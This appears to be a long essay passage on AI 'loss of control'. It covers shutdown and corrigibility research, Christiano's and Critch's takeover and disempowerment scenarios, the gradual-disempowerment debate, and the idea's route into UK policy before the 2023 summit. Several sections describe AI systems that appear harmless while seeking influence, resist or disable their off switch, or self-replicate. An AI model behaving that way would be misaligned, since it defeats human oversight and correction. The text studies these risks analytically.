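*Corrigibility* (2015), published the year before, had tried to solve the shutdown problem without any uncertainty. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI in Berkeley wrote it with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off. They kept the system's objective fixed and asked whether they could add something to the objective that would make the system accept shutdown without otherwise changing its behaviour.

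Their approach drew on utility indifference, an idea Armstrong had named in a 2010 report at Oxford. Roughly, the designers add back the score the system would lose by being shut down. If the ordering program expects to score 10 by staying on and 0 by shutting down, they add a bonus of exactly 10 whenever the shopkeeper presses the switch. The program then gains nothing by stopping him or by provoking him into pressing it.

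According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, indifference is the best this method can achieve. An indifferent program does not resist being switched off, but it has no reason to preserve the switch. It would not repair loose wiring, and it would remove the switch if that let it carry out its orders slightly faster. Russell's uncertain machine has a reason to keep the switch working, but that reason depends on how competent it judges the person holding the switch to be. The indifferent machine would let even the toddler turn it off. Which is better depends on whether one is more afraid of incompetent people or of machines that misjudge people's competence.

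### Loss of control without a rebellion

Making a robot more deferential can also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a designer who makes a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants so that it will defer more. The robot becomes worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss in usefulness is steeper when it has more options. They concluded that systems that let people turn them off will probably produce less value. A company with rivals may therefore prefer a machine that asks less often. The off-switch game doesn't include rivals, but two other researchers with ties to Berkeley described how competition might lead people to lose control even if no machine tried to take it from them.

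Paul Christiano, who had taken his doctorate at Berkeley, was working on alignment at OpenAI when he wrote *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). *What failure looks like* was meant to replace the stereotype of a malicious system that takes its makers by surprise, and it describes failure in two parts. In 2023 Christiano was one of the experts who commented on the British government's discussion paper.

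The first part is about measurement. Trial and error works very well for improving what people can measure quickly, but much less well for what they actually care about. A police force can learn by experiment how to reduce reported crimes, for instance, more easily than how to prevent crime. Machine learning widens the gap because it can try far more strategies. In Christiano's scenario, police forces end up suppressing complaints and creating a false sense of security, and investors own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is having an effect on the world.

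In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper," people at first notice these failures and choose better measures. Eventually the systems become too complicated for people to fix without help, so they automate the repairs too, and the repairs also aim at something easy to measure. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they really are getting richer. A country that slows down falls behind the others.

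The second part is about systems that seek influence. Training searches through a huge number of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. A policy that sought influence would also score well, because good scores are how a system gets people to use it. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such policies, but he worried that many different goals could lead to them. He was somewhat reassured that training changes a system in small steps, so it might learn roughly the right behaviour before it was sophisticated enough to seek influence.

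If influence-seeking systems spread, people would have trouble removing them, since rewarding systems that seem harmless also rewards those that are good at seeming harmless. This is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that it involves many systems across the economy. The systems behave well until society could no longer recover from all of them failing at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures. Control could also be lost quietly, when military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

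The *International AI Safety Report* calls the first part passive loss of control and the second active. Christiano thought that the first would make the second easier. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he explained why people might be unable to go back. Once they had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, almost everyone doing anything in the world, by then mostly machines, would oppose reversing the change.

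Some readers took this as a fairly peaceful story in which people merely become irrelevant. A commenter on the post objected that by then any army worth having would be robotic, so the systems could take what they wanted by force. That is a fair criticism of how the post reads, but the whimper scenario describes how people lose control and doesn't imply that they will be left in peace afterwards.

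### The production web

Andrew Critch, a former research fellow at MIRI, made competition the main cause. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, told a story about companies that he called the production web. In its first version, it goes like this:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies turn it into assistants that recommend more profitable decisions to managers.
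2. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work, including settling conflicts between staff. Companies that do not use it fall behind.
3. The most automated companies trade with each other in materials, construction and utilities, because they can make deals faster that way. Together they can build almost anything and no longer need other companies.
4. One of them develops a software engineer that can improve the management software. Within a few years, machines replace the remaining workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
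5. Banks run by people are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail. They also have no legal case, because competition law asks whether consumers are worse off, and goods are cheap and plentiful.
6. Even the companies' boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. When people finally agree that something is wrong, they depend on the factories too much, and the companies defend them too well, for anyone to shut them down.
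7. The companies no longer need to please people. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not, gradually run out.

Critch then changed the details but kept the same ending. In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand regular reports from the companies. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries either do the same or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the whole system down, but the governments find they could only do so by fighting a civil war.

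Critch called a process like this a robust agent-agnostic process. A harmless example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others carry on and that person catches up, and it does not much matter who walks in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave it. Similarly, Critch thought that correcting or shutting down one AI system or company might not stop the production web, since another would take its place. He wanted AI systems to have strong preferences against marginalising people. He also wanted to reduce competitive pressure, which those preferences would not do.

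The story is weakest at the last step. If each company's systems serve its shareholders, it is hard to see why they would help destroy the water supply that the shareholders drink from. The story is most plausible if the boards gradually stop checking. A board that reviews every major decision is slower than its rivals, so it lets the software act without its approval, and each time the company's actions move a little further from what its owners want. The boards might all want everyone to slow down but fail to reach an agreement. That is possible, but Critch's post does not show that it is likely, or how far the companies would have to stray before the owners intervened.

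### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extended this reasoning from companies to society as a whole. It argued that the economy, culture and states have served people reasonably well partly because people vote, shop and protest, but mostly because these systems could not work without people. AI might remove that dependence.

People earn money by working and spend it on what they want. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and workers have received about 60% of its national income for over a century. If machines did the work more cheaply, money would stop flowing mainly to workers, and production would shift to meet other demands. States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who could refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compared a state funded by AI profits to oil states, whose governments can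 be less responsive to citizens because they do not need their taxes. In culture, an ideology that destroys its believers tends to die with them, but that limit would disappear if machines could keep the ideology going.

Using one of these systems to repair another could cause further harm. If the state taxed the AI companies and shared out the money, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them, so the remedy for the economy would worsen the political problem. Companies would also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.

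The paper distinguished two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably and even grow richer while making fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot afford necessities because machines use land and energy more profitably. The paper described either outcome as an existential catastrophe if permanent. It proposed measuring the trend, for instance by tracking AI's share of national income and the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, but acknowledged that nobody had a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

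Most of this is reasoning about incentives, and the oil states are its best evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for something similar on a small scale, examining whether people came away from real conversations with language models holding distorted beliefs or value judgements that were not authentically their own. It connected this to the larger scenario by arguing that if teams of people and AI systems produced work that fitted human values less well, but still outcompeted people working alone, important work would drift away from those values. The study supports the idea that individual users can lose some of their own judgement, but the claim about competition remains a hypothesis.

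*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a reply on the AI Alignment Forum, accepts that people may stop earning wages. But it argues that humans will still own the companies and will receive the income if AI systems invest honestly on their behalf. Governments could also tax whatever the machines earned. This points to a few people owning nearly everything, which would be terrible for the rest but would not be a loss of control by humanity as a whole. The critic makes the same point about politics. The leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would have truthful advisers to warn them if they were about to lose power, and there would be few enough leaders to reach an agreement.

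The critic therefore concluded that convincing versions of the scenario either need misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. The critic guessed that everyone losing power even though researchers have solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either of those. The critic also doubted that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, since a well-aligned system might make better ones, and thought that a problem that develops slowly leaves time to respond.

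The dispute is partly about what alignment means. The critic's aligned AI tells people the truth and represents their interests. Kulveit and colleagues had in mind systems that do what they are told, on behalf of companies and governments whose incentives may already differ from what most people want. The reply is quite persuasive if alignment is used in the critic's sense, although it assumes that people would choose to build and use such systems. The critic's own attempt at a stronger version of the scenario casts doubt on that assumption. In it, about 20 leading companies compete, people come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, and the minority who want honest advice lose influence.

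The suggestion that there will be time to respond is less convincing. Kulveit and colleagues had argued that the means of responding would weaken, since governments would depend less on their citizens and be better at preventing protests. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a later post on the same forum, describes how people often avoid this argument by treating it as an old story of Christiano's or by leaving the problem to future aligned AI systems.

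The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objected in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people in these scenarios are too passive. Jedlička pointed out that feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* only ever makes things worse, whereas societies have often fought over new technologies and changed their course. Fear of losing control could itself cause political conflict long before anyone lost it, just as a bank can fail because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money.

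This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. It is less fair as a description of the whole literature, because Christiano expected populist movements for reform and people demand a shutdown in Critch's third version. Both thought competition would make these efforts fail. Jedlička's historical examples do not settle whether it would, because in most of them the people resisting a technology were still needed as workers and soldiers.

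### Whether a machine has to misbehave

In Russell's account, people lose control because a machine pursues the wrong objective, and the remedy is to change the machine. In Critch's, people could lose control even if the machines did what their owners asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single system or event to blame. Christiano's account falls somewhere between Russell's and Critch's. No AI system rebels in its first part, but he was describing what happens if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what people want.

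The shopkeeper's program can show how the two ideas differ. Suppose the owners of two rival shops must each decide whether to replace their buyer with a program. If both keep their buyers, each owner gets 5. If only one automates, he undercuts the other and gets 8, while his rival gets 0. If both automate, each gets 3, and after a few years neither could run his shop without the program. Each program announces its plan and waits for approval, as Russell would like. Each owner approves, because he does better by automating, whatever the other does. Both end up with 3 instead of 5, although neither program has interfered with its off switch.

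The off-switch game does not capture this because it has only one human, whose decision shows what is good for her, whereas the owner's approval shows only what is good for him given what his rival may do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that their two players could, at the extreme, represent the human race and all AI systems together. But no one person can press the switch for the human race. In the production web, many people hold switches, and each would lose by pressing his own first.

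A defender of Russell could reply that a program that understood the owners would know that both prefer 5 to 3, and would help them make a deal. The critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* expected something like this, since the same few parties would meet repeatedly and could punish anyone who broke an agreement. Two shopkeepers on one street might well manage it, but it is harder for thousands of companies in countries that distrust each other, and competition law may forbid some of the deals. Russell did not think that better objectives would solve everything. In *Human Compatible* he worried that people might hand over so much of the running of their civilisation to machines that they forgot how to do it, and he thought the cure was more cultural than technical.

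The disagreement affects what a government should look for. If control is lost because of a machine's objectives, testers can hope to find the fault by examining the machine, although Bostrom's treacherous turn suggests that the machine might hide it. If competition alone can cause the loss of control, testers could examine each shop's program separately and find nothing wrong with either.

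## How the idea reached the British government

The Office for Artificial Intelligence published the UK government's *National AI Strategy* in September 2021, two years before the summit. The strategy dealt mostly with how Britain could profit from AI and regulate it, but in one sentence towards the end it stated that the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do any task people can, and a non-aligned system is one with the wrong goals.

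The sentence has no source and is followed by a discussion of deepfakes, misinformation and attacks on infrastructure. The passage also covers protecting Britain from "bad actors using AI" and from risks "inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself". These are close to the two categories the government later chose for Bletchley, although the passage does not describe unsafe technology as escaping anyone's control. Two of the ten actions at the end of the chapter followed from this passage. Officials would coordinate an assessment of long-term AI safety, and they would work with defence, national security and leading researchers to understand how to prevent catastrophic risks.

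The UK government had promised a white paper on AI regulation for early 2022, but did not publish it until March 2023. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government asked existing regulators to apply general principles such as fairness and transparency, at first without a new law. It also planned a central team to look for risks that no single regulator covered, including "high impact but low probability" risks such as existential risks from AGI and AI biosecurity risks. Although the government now used the word "existential", it proposed only to assess and monitor these risks. A researcher quoted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge still found the passage encouraging and looked forward to advising the government.

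### The spring of 2023

On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if they refused. Straight after a question about nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace people, the letter includes the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" It doesn't define "loss of control", which could mean a superintelligent machine escaping its makers, as Bostrom feared, or an economy that nobody can stop, as in Critch's production web.

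The letter's notes list a dozen works as evidence that AI can pose profound risks, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Russell's *Human Compatible* and Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. The list is the clearest written link between the Oxford and Berkeley arguments and the words "loss of control". However, it links the arguments to a campaign rather than to the British government, which did not use the phrase for one of its two categories until six months later. The list is also a poor guide to who agreed with whom, because it includes a paper critical of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, and Gebru's institute strongly criticised the letter.

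One of the people who signed was Ian Hogarth, an investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups. In April, he published an essay in the *Financial Times*, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023), in which he described asking an AI researcher at a dinner in London how far away AGI was. "It's possible from now onwards," the researcher replied. Hogarth used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself. He thought it could be "a force beyond our control or understanding" and might destroy the human race.

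To explain how this might happen, Hogarth used Russell's example, from a 2021 lecture, of the machine that makes the oceans less acidic. His own annual survey of the industry had found that fewer than 100 people worked on alignment at the main AGI laboratories in 2021, including about 2% of the staff at DeepMind and 7% at OpenAI. He proposed that only a highly secure, intergovernmental facility should be allowed to work on God-like AI, and urged officials to question the heads of AI companies under oath. He also disclosed that he owned a small stake in Anthropic, one of the companies in the race.

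Sunak announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce the same month, according to UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023). On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in London. The joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists the risks they discussed, "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". That phrase summarises the conversation rather than quoting Sunak, and it does not show who raised the subject. But two months after the white paper, the prime minister was discussing existential threats with the companies, and the statement did not call those threats improbable.

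According to the New Statesman (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. The magazine mentions the briefing only in passing, in an account of a 2024 cabinet meeting, so it is evidence that the briefing took place but not of what Sunak concluded from it.

On 30 May, more than 350 scientists and industry leaders agreed in a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war (Hayward, 2023, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*). The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised the statement. The signatories did not explain how AI might cause extinction. Their statement covers both a pandemic that terrorists design with AI's help and a machine that nobody can switch off, so it supports concern about misuse as much as concern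 about loss of control.

CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* says the statement and the standing of its signatories demanded the attention of leaders around the world. Sunak responded that he was "looking very carefully" at risks of this kind, according to Laurie Clarke's 2023 Politico article, *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*. He had discussed the subject with the company heads six days earlier, so the statement cannot have introduced him to it.

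Sunak announced the summit in June, when policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). Hogarth became chair of the Taskforce the same month, which put him in charge of the government's research on advanced AI. Two months earlier, he had used Russell's example in a national newspaper to explain why people might lose control of advanced AI.

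### The Taskforce and its partners

The Taskforce's purpose changed over that summer. In May, the joint statement with the companies had linked it to better public services as well as to safety. By 7 September, when the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report, it had added "frontier" to its name and described its job as building a research team that could "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". Politico reported that the original plan was to build up British AI capability and that the new emphasis on safety came with Hogarth's appointment. Other things had happened between April and September, but this change is the best sign that an appointment affected what the government did.

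When Hogarth arrived, he found one researcher in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) who had worked on frontier AI. Eleven weeks later, he boasted that his team had more than 50 years of such experience combined. The table lists the advisers and staff most relevant to the argument about influence, along with Jess Whittlestone, who was advising officials while working at a think tank.

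| Person | Role in government, 2023 | Background | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the Taskforce, reporting to the prime minister and the technology secretary | AI investor who signed the pause letter | Frontier AI Taskforce, Hogarth |
| Yoshua Bengio | Member of its advisory board | Deep-learning pioneer at the Université de Montréal | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| Paul Christiano | Member of its advisory board | Alignment researcher, formerly at OpenAI, and co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Frontier AI Taskforce |
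| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the board and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit | Start-up investor and chair of ARIA, a government research funder | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | Head of a machine-learning group at Oxford, where he kept his post | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| David Krueger | Helped plan the research programme | Alignment researcher at Cambridge | Frontier AI Taskforce |
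| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Adviser at DSIT from April | Interrupted a PhD under Krueger to join | Frontier AI Taskforce, Politico |
| Jess Whittlestone | Informal adviser to DSIT teams, about to join for one day a week | Head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) | Politico |

Christiano published his account of how people might lose control, with or without a rebellion by machines, four years before he joined the board. This makes him the most direct link between the Berkeley arguments and the Taskforce, but the report does not record what he advised. He was one of seven board members. Three others worked in national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and one was a family doctor, Helen Stokes-Lampard, who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.

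Gal is weaker evidence of Oxford's influence. He was an Oxford academic, but he led a machine learning group and did not come from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom does not appear on the board or among the named staff. The Taskforce hired people with experience at the Center for Human Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley, though the report does not name them or give their number. Others had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit.

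The Taskforce also announced four partner organisations:

- **ARC Evals**, the testing team of Christiano's ARC, had examined models from OpenAI and Anthropic for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to get resources and copy themselves without human help.
- **The Center for AI Safety**, which had organised the extinction statement, would help the Taskforce reach other scientists.
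- **Trail of Bits**, a security company, would study cyber-attacks.
- **The Collective Intelligence Project** would work on the social effects of frontier models.

Of the partners, ARC Evals did the work closest to active loss of control. A system that can acquire computers and copy itself has two of the abilities that Bostrom expected a machine to want for almost any goal. ARC Evals was Christiano's own organisation, so he advised the Taskforce while his organisation worked for it. The report mentions both facts and states that appointments would follow DSIT's normal rules on conflicts of interest, but it doesn't explain how these would apply to him.

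The network had grown to 11 partners by 30 October, according to Hogarth in the Taskforce's second progress report, and their subjects now included deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The Taskforce had also recruited Jade Leung from OpenAI and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in the social harms of AI, according to techUK (2024). Leung has since become technology chief of what is now the AI Security Institute and the prime minister's AI adviser. Chowdhury's recruitment suggests that the Taskforce was not hiring only people who worried about extinction.

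### The think tanks and the guest list

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that former civil servants set up in 2020, worked on AI policy. In July 2023 they published a paper with staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft on how to regulate frontier models, including whether developers of the most powerful models should need a licence.

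CLTR then presented the paper at No. 10 Downing Street to Sunak's special advisers on AI and senior DSIT officials. Politico learned of this from a CLTR memo, which makes it the best-documented occasion when one of these think tanks put its case to the centre of government. In September the government renamed its Taskforce and said that the summit it had announced in June would focus entirely on frontier AI. The timing suggests that the paper helped spread the term, but the companies were already working on the subject and could have spread it themselves. Britain also did not introduce the licences.

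The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) also used ordinary channels. *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, its response to the consultation on the white paper, praised the government for recognising that foundation models might need different rules from other AI, and pointed out that worry about "societal-scale risks" had grown since March. Any organisation could answer the consultation, so the response shows what CLTR wanted but little about whether anyone listened.

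The summit's guest list included ARC, the Center for AI Safety, CLTR, GovAI and the Future of Life Institute. It also included Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, but not the Future of Humanity Institute under its own name. Organisations known mainly for their work on present harms, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, were invited too. An invitation is poor evidence that a guest helped choose the agenda, and the government had named its two risk categories more than a month before it published the list.

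The attendee list included 40 firms and industry bodies, 20 of them with headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). In RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, Stephanie Hare complained about the absence of trade unions, human rights groups and children's organisations. She thought the events the government held beforehand could not make up for it.

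### How strong the evidence of influence is

Citations are the best evidence of where an argument came from. Hogarth cited Russell, and the pause letter cited Bostrom, Russell and Carlsmith, but the government gave no source for its sentence on non-aligned AGI in 2021, its line on existential risk in the white paper or its phrase about existential threats in May. Someone in the Office for AI must have known the term "non-aligned", but the strategy does not name who suggested it.

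Appointments show who had access to officials, and sometimes what they believed when they arrived. Hogarth's appointment is the strongest evidence because he published his views shortly before taking the job, and the Taskforce then moved towards them. For most of the others, the only evidence is a job title. Nothing the Taskforce published in September shows that Krueger or Christiano suggested making loss of control a category for the summit.

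In June 2023, Clifford told a conference of effective altruists in London that they should consider joining the government or working there on secondment. The effective altruism movement began at Oxford with the question of how to do the most good with charitable donations, and parts of it now treat AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Clifford said that most people in policy had never encountered the arguments about risk that his audience knew well. He also warned that hyping an apocalypse was not usually an effective way to persuade them.

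Luke Kemp, a research affiliate at CSER who did not identify as an effective altruist, told Politico that there had definitely been a push to place people from existential risk organisations in policy jobs. He had objected to it because he thought researchers with such close ties to the bodies they wanted to regulate could not be trusted to be fair. Kemp had no obvious reason to exaggerate his own field's efforts, so his testimony is good evidence that the push existed. Clifford's speech supports it, although he was asking for volunteers and did not claim that they had changed any decision.

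*Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (Heale, 2023) reported Sunak's warning, in a speech on 26 October, that humanity could end up "losing control of AI completely" to a superintelligence. The combination of superintelligence, lost control and extinction is recognisably Bostrom's. By then, though, Sunak could have met it in Hogarth's essay, in a briefing from Hassabis or in any of the newspapers that covered the extinction statement, so the speech does not show how the argument reached him.

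### The charge of capture

Clarke argued in Politico on 14 September that effective altruists had helped to push existential risk up the British agenda. Much of the article concerned funding. Three of the Taskforce's four partners had support from donors in the movement. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, had given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety and $1.5 million to ARC. ARC also received $3.25 million from a fund set up by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and early investor in DeepMind, and $1.25 million from the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. ARC promised to return the Bankman-Fried money after his business collapsed. Krueger had a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy to reduce the risk of extinction from "out-of-control AI systems".

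Shared funders are weak evidence of what anybody told a minister. Donors look for people who already agree with them, so Krueger's views may have led to his grant rather than the other way round. The funding is better evidence of why certain organisations were able to help when the government suddenly wanted outside help with frontier AI. Three of the four it announced could take part partly because these donors had funded them.

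Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) made the harshest version of the charge, arguing that billionaires' money had made fringe ideas respectable and that "The weirdos have captured Westminster". This is hard to reconcile with the Taskforce's advisory board, on which national security officials outnumbered AI researchers by three to two. The government wanted advice about biological weapons and cyber-attacks, which gave it its own reasons to look at advanced models.

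Others thought AI companies were capturing the government. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI, argued that talk of frontier models was a way of insisting that big technology firms be included in discussions, since they were developing the models. Licences might also protect the leading firms from smaller rivals. The published record gives some support to the concern about company influence. Sunak's best-documented conversations about existential threats were with the heads of AI companies, and no comparable record shows him discussing them with Bostrom or Russell.

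Andrea Miotti, then head of strategy at the AI safety company Conjecture, also spoke of regulatory capture, but his complaint was nearly the opposite of Aitken's. She feared that talk of extinction was distracting people from the harms AI was already causing, while he thought that effective altruists who worried about AI had become "very subservient to the AI companies" because the two groups mixed so much. If he was right, the companies could benefit from the concern without having invented it, because its advocates deferred to them.

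The companies' history also makes it hard to treat the worry as a marketing trick of 2023. Hogarth recalled that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI the "number one risk for this century" in 2011. DeepMind was small then, and the summit was twelve years away. Still, a company that sincerely holds this belief may prefer rules that suit its business.

A government spokesperson disputed the influence of effective altruism on its policy, and another said that Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement". The second denial was narrow, since someone can find the movement's arguments persuasive without belonging to it. Michael Levine of Open Philanthropy gave a better reply to the charge that the movement served the AI companies. He said that people inspired by effective altruism had warned about AI before the current companies existed, and that many of the organisations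 his foundation funded were supporting strong regulation over industry's objections. Politico described effective altruists as broadly wanting superintelligent AI at all costs, but it also linked them to the letter calling for a pause, which supports Levine's point.

Haydn Belfield, a CSER researcher who identified as an effective altruist, offered a different explanation for the sudden success. Groups like his had been petitioning the government for years about pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and he was not sure they had got any better at it. "I just think the world's gotten worse," he said. The timing mostly supports his view. Years of petitioning had coincided with only a sentence in 2021 and a line in the white paper. After OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 and hundreds of experts signed public warnings, the government announced a summit on the same ideas within three months. The groups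 may still have had influence, because they had people and papers ready when the government began to ask.

Another reply is that some of the most prominent people who worried about AI had made their names outside effective altruism. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. By April 2023 Hinton had told CBS News that extinction by a misaligned AI was "not inconceivable", and Bengio had signed the pause letter. LeCun mocked the letter, so the three men's shared expertise clearly did not determine their views. Hinton's and Bengio's standing helps explain why ministers listened, whatever effective altruists were doing. It explains less about where their worry came from, and the letter Bengio signed cites Bostrom, Russell and Carlsmith.

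## How the summit was limited to misuse and loss of control

The UK government's early descriptions of the summit did not mention loss of control. On 4 September 2023 the government announced that the meeting would focus on risks that the most powerful AI systems created or made significantly worse. The only example it gave was the spread of information that could undermine biosecurity. Ministers gave MPs the same example on 19 September (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). The scope paper, published six days later, listed loss of control as one of the summit's two risk categories.

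Officials had probably been thinking about it for longer. In PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, described the government's summer proposal for the summit as "very much about existential risk and biosecurity". If he was right, the September announcements left out a subject the government was already discussing with outsiders.

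### The test for inclusion

In the scope paper, the UK government defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and reducing harm from AI. The harm could be deliberate or accidental, could affect anyone from one person to the whole world, and could be physical, psychological or economic. By this definition, a program that unfairly refuses someone a loan is a safety problem. But the summit would cover only a "small set of potential harms" that were most likely to happen at the frontier of AI or, in a few cases, through specific narrow systems.

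A diagram in the scope paper compares general and narrow systems by risk. The UK government reprinted it in the discussion paper with a written description, which lists four kinds of system:

| | General systems | Narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | Frontier AI, such as the best large language models | Those with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering |
| Out of scope | Foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) below the frontier | Those with low risk |

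The test is about harms, but the diagram only shows which systems are in scope, and the same model might help to design a virus, write fake news and discriminate against job applicants. A focus on frontier systems justifies limiting the summit to misuse and loss of control only if these two harms depend on the most capable models much more than the others do. That is plausible for new biological weapons and for a machine that outwits its makers, but less obvious for cyber-attacks, which people carried out for decades without AI. The government did not argue for this assumption in the scope paper.

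The test also excludes some ways of losing control. The shopkeeper's ordering program, for example, is a low-risk narrow system, so it is out of scope even if nobody in the shop can manage without it.

### The two definitions

| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | A "bad actor" with help from AI | "Advanced systems" |
| Examples | Biological and cyber-attacks, development of dangerous technologies, interference with critical systems | None |
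| Harm | Significant, including loss of life | Not stated |

The government described loss of control only as risks that "could emerge from advanced systems that we would seek to be aligned" with people's values and intentions. A reader could gather that the danger was uncertain and came from the systems themselves rather than from criminals using them. Alignment was evidently part of the problem, although the scope paper's glossary does not define the word.

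The government did not explain what would go wrong. People would want almost any system to be aligned, and the government did not say that these systems might fail to be. It also did not explain who would lose control, of what, or whether they could get it back. "We" might mean the British government, the companies or everyone on Earth.

Taken literally, the phrase fits a recruitment program that marks down women, since its owners would presumably want it to reflect their values. The government treated biased output as an alignment problem in the discussion paper, yet it excluded bias from the summit's focus a few paragraphs after this definition. Readers therefore had to rely mostly on the name "loss of control" to tell which risks were included, and the name helped only those who already knew the arguments behind it.

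The scope paper does not mention existential risk, power-seeking or superintelligence. The government had kept the idea of alignment from the Oxford and Berkeley literature but left out the reasons why a lack of it might be disastrous. Readers who knew Carlsmith's work could supply those reasons themselves. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, published that October, quotes the definitions of misuse and loss of control, calls both categories pathways to existential risk, and treats misaligned power-seeking as one class of loss of control.

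After the summit, Clifford described loss of control in two other ways. In *What does the future of AI look like?*, he said it meant advanced systems behaving in ways that do not match what people value or intend. This description at least includes the failure, but the recruitment program still fits it. On 8 November he told MPs about the more catastrophic risks of putting ever more social and economic processes under the control of AI, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). That is close to passive loss of control. By then the discussion paper had covered both forms, but the prime minister's representative was still describing the risk in different ways.

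### What the government left to others

The government said the summit would not focus on three kinds of wider harm: misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation, by which it meant software doing tasks faster, better and more cheaply than people. It said it was not minimising these harms, but thought that existing international processes and each country's own policies could deal with them best, and that the summit should not duplicate this work. It pointed to the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe, the G7's Hiroshima process and, in Britain, the white paper on AI regulation.

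This is a sensible way to plan a two-day meeting if the other bodies do their part. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, doubted that the white paper would do this, because it "makes no regulatory changes". The government also applied its reasoning unevenly. Every country at the summit already belonged to the treaty against biological weapons, as CSIS noted, yet biological attacks were the scope paper's first example of misuse. One could reply that the treaty doesn't cover what a language model may tell people, but Edwards was also arguing that existing rules have gaps, in her case on bias.

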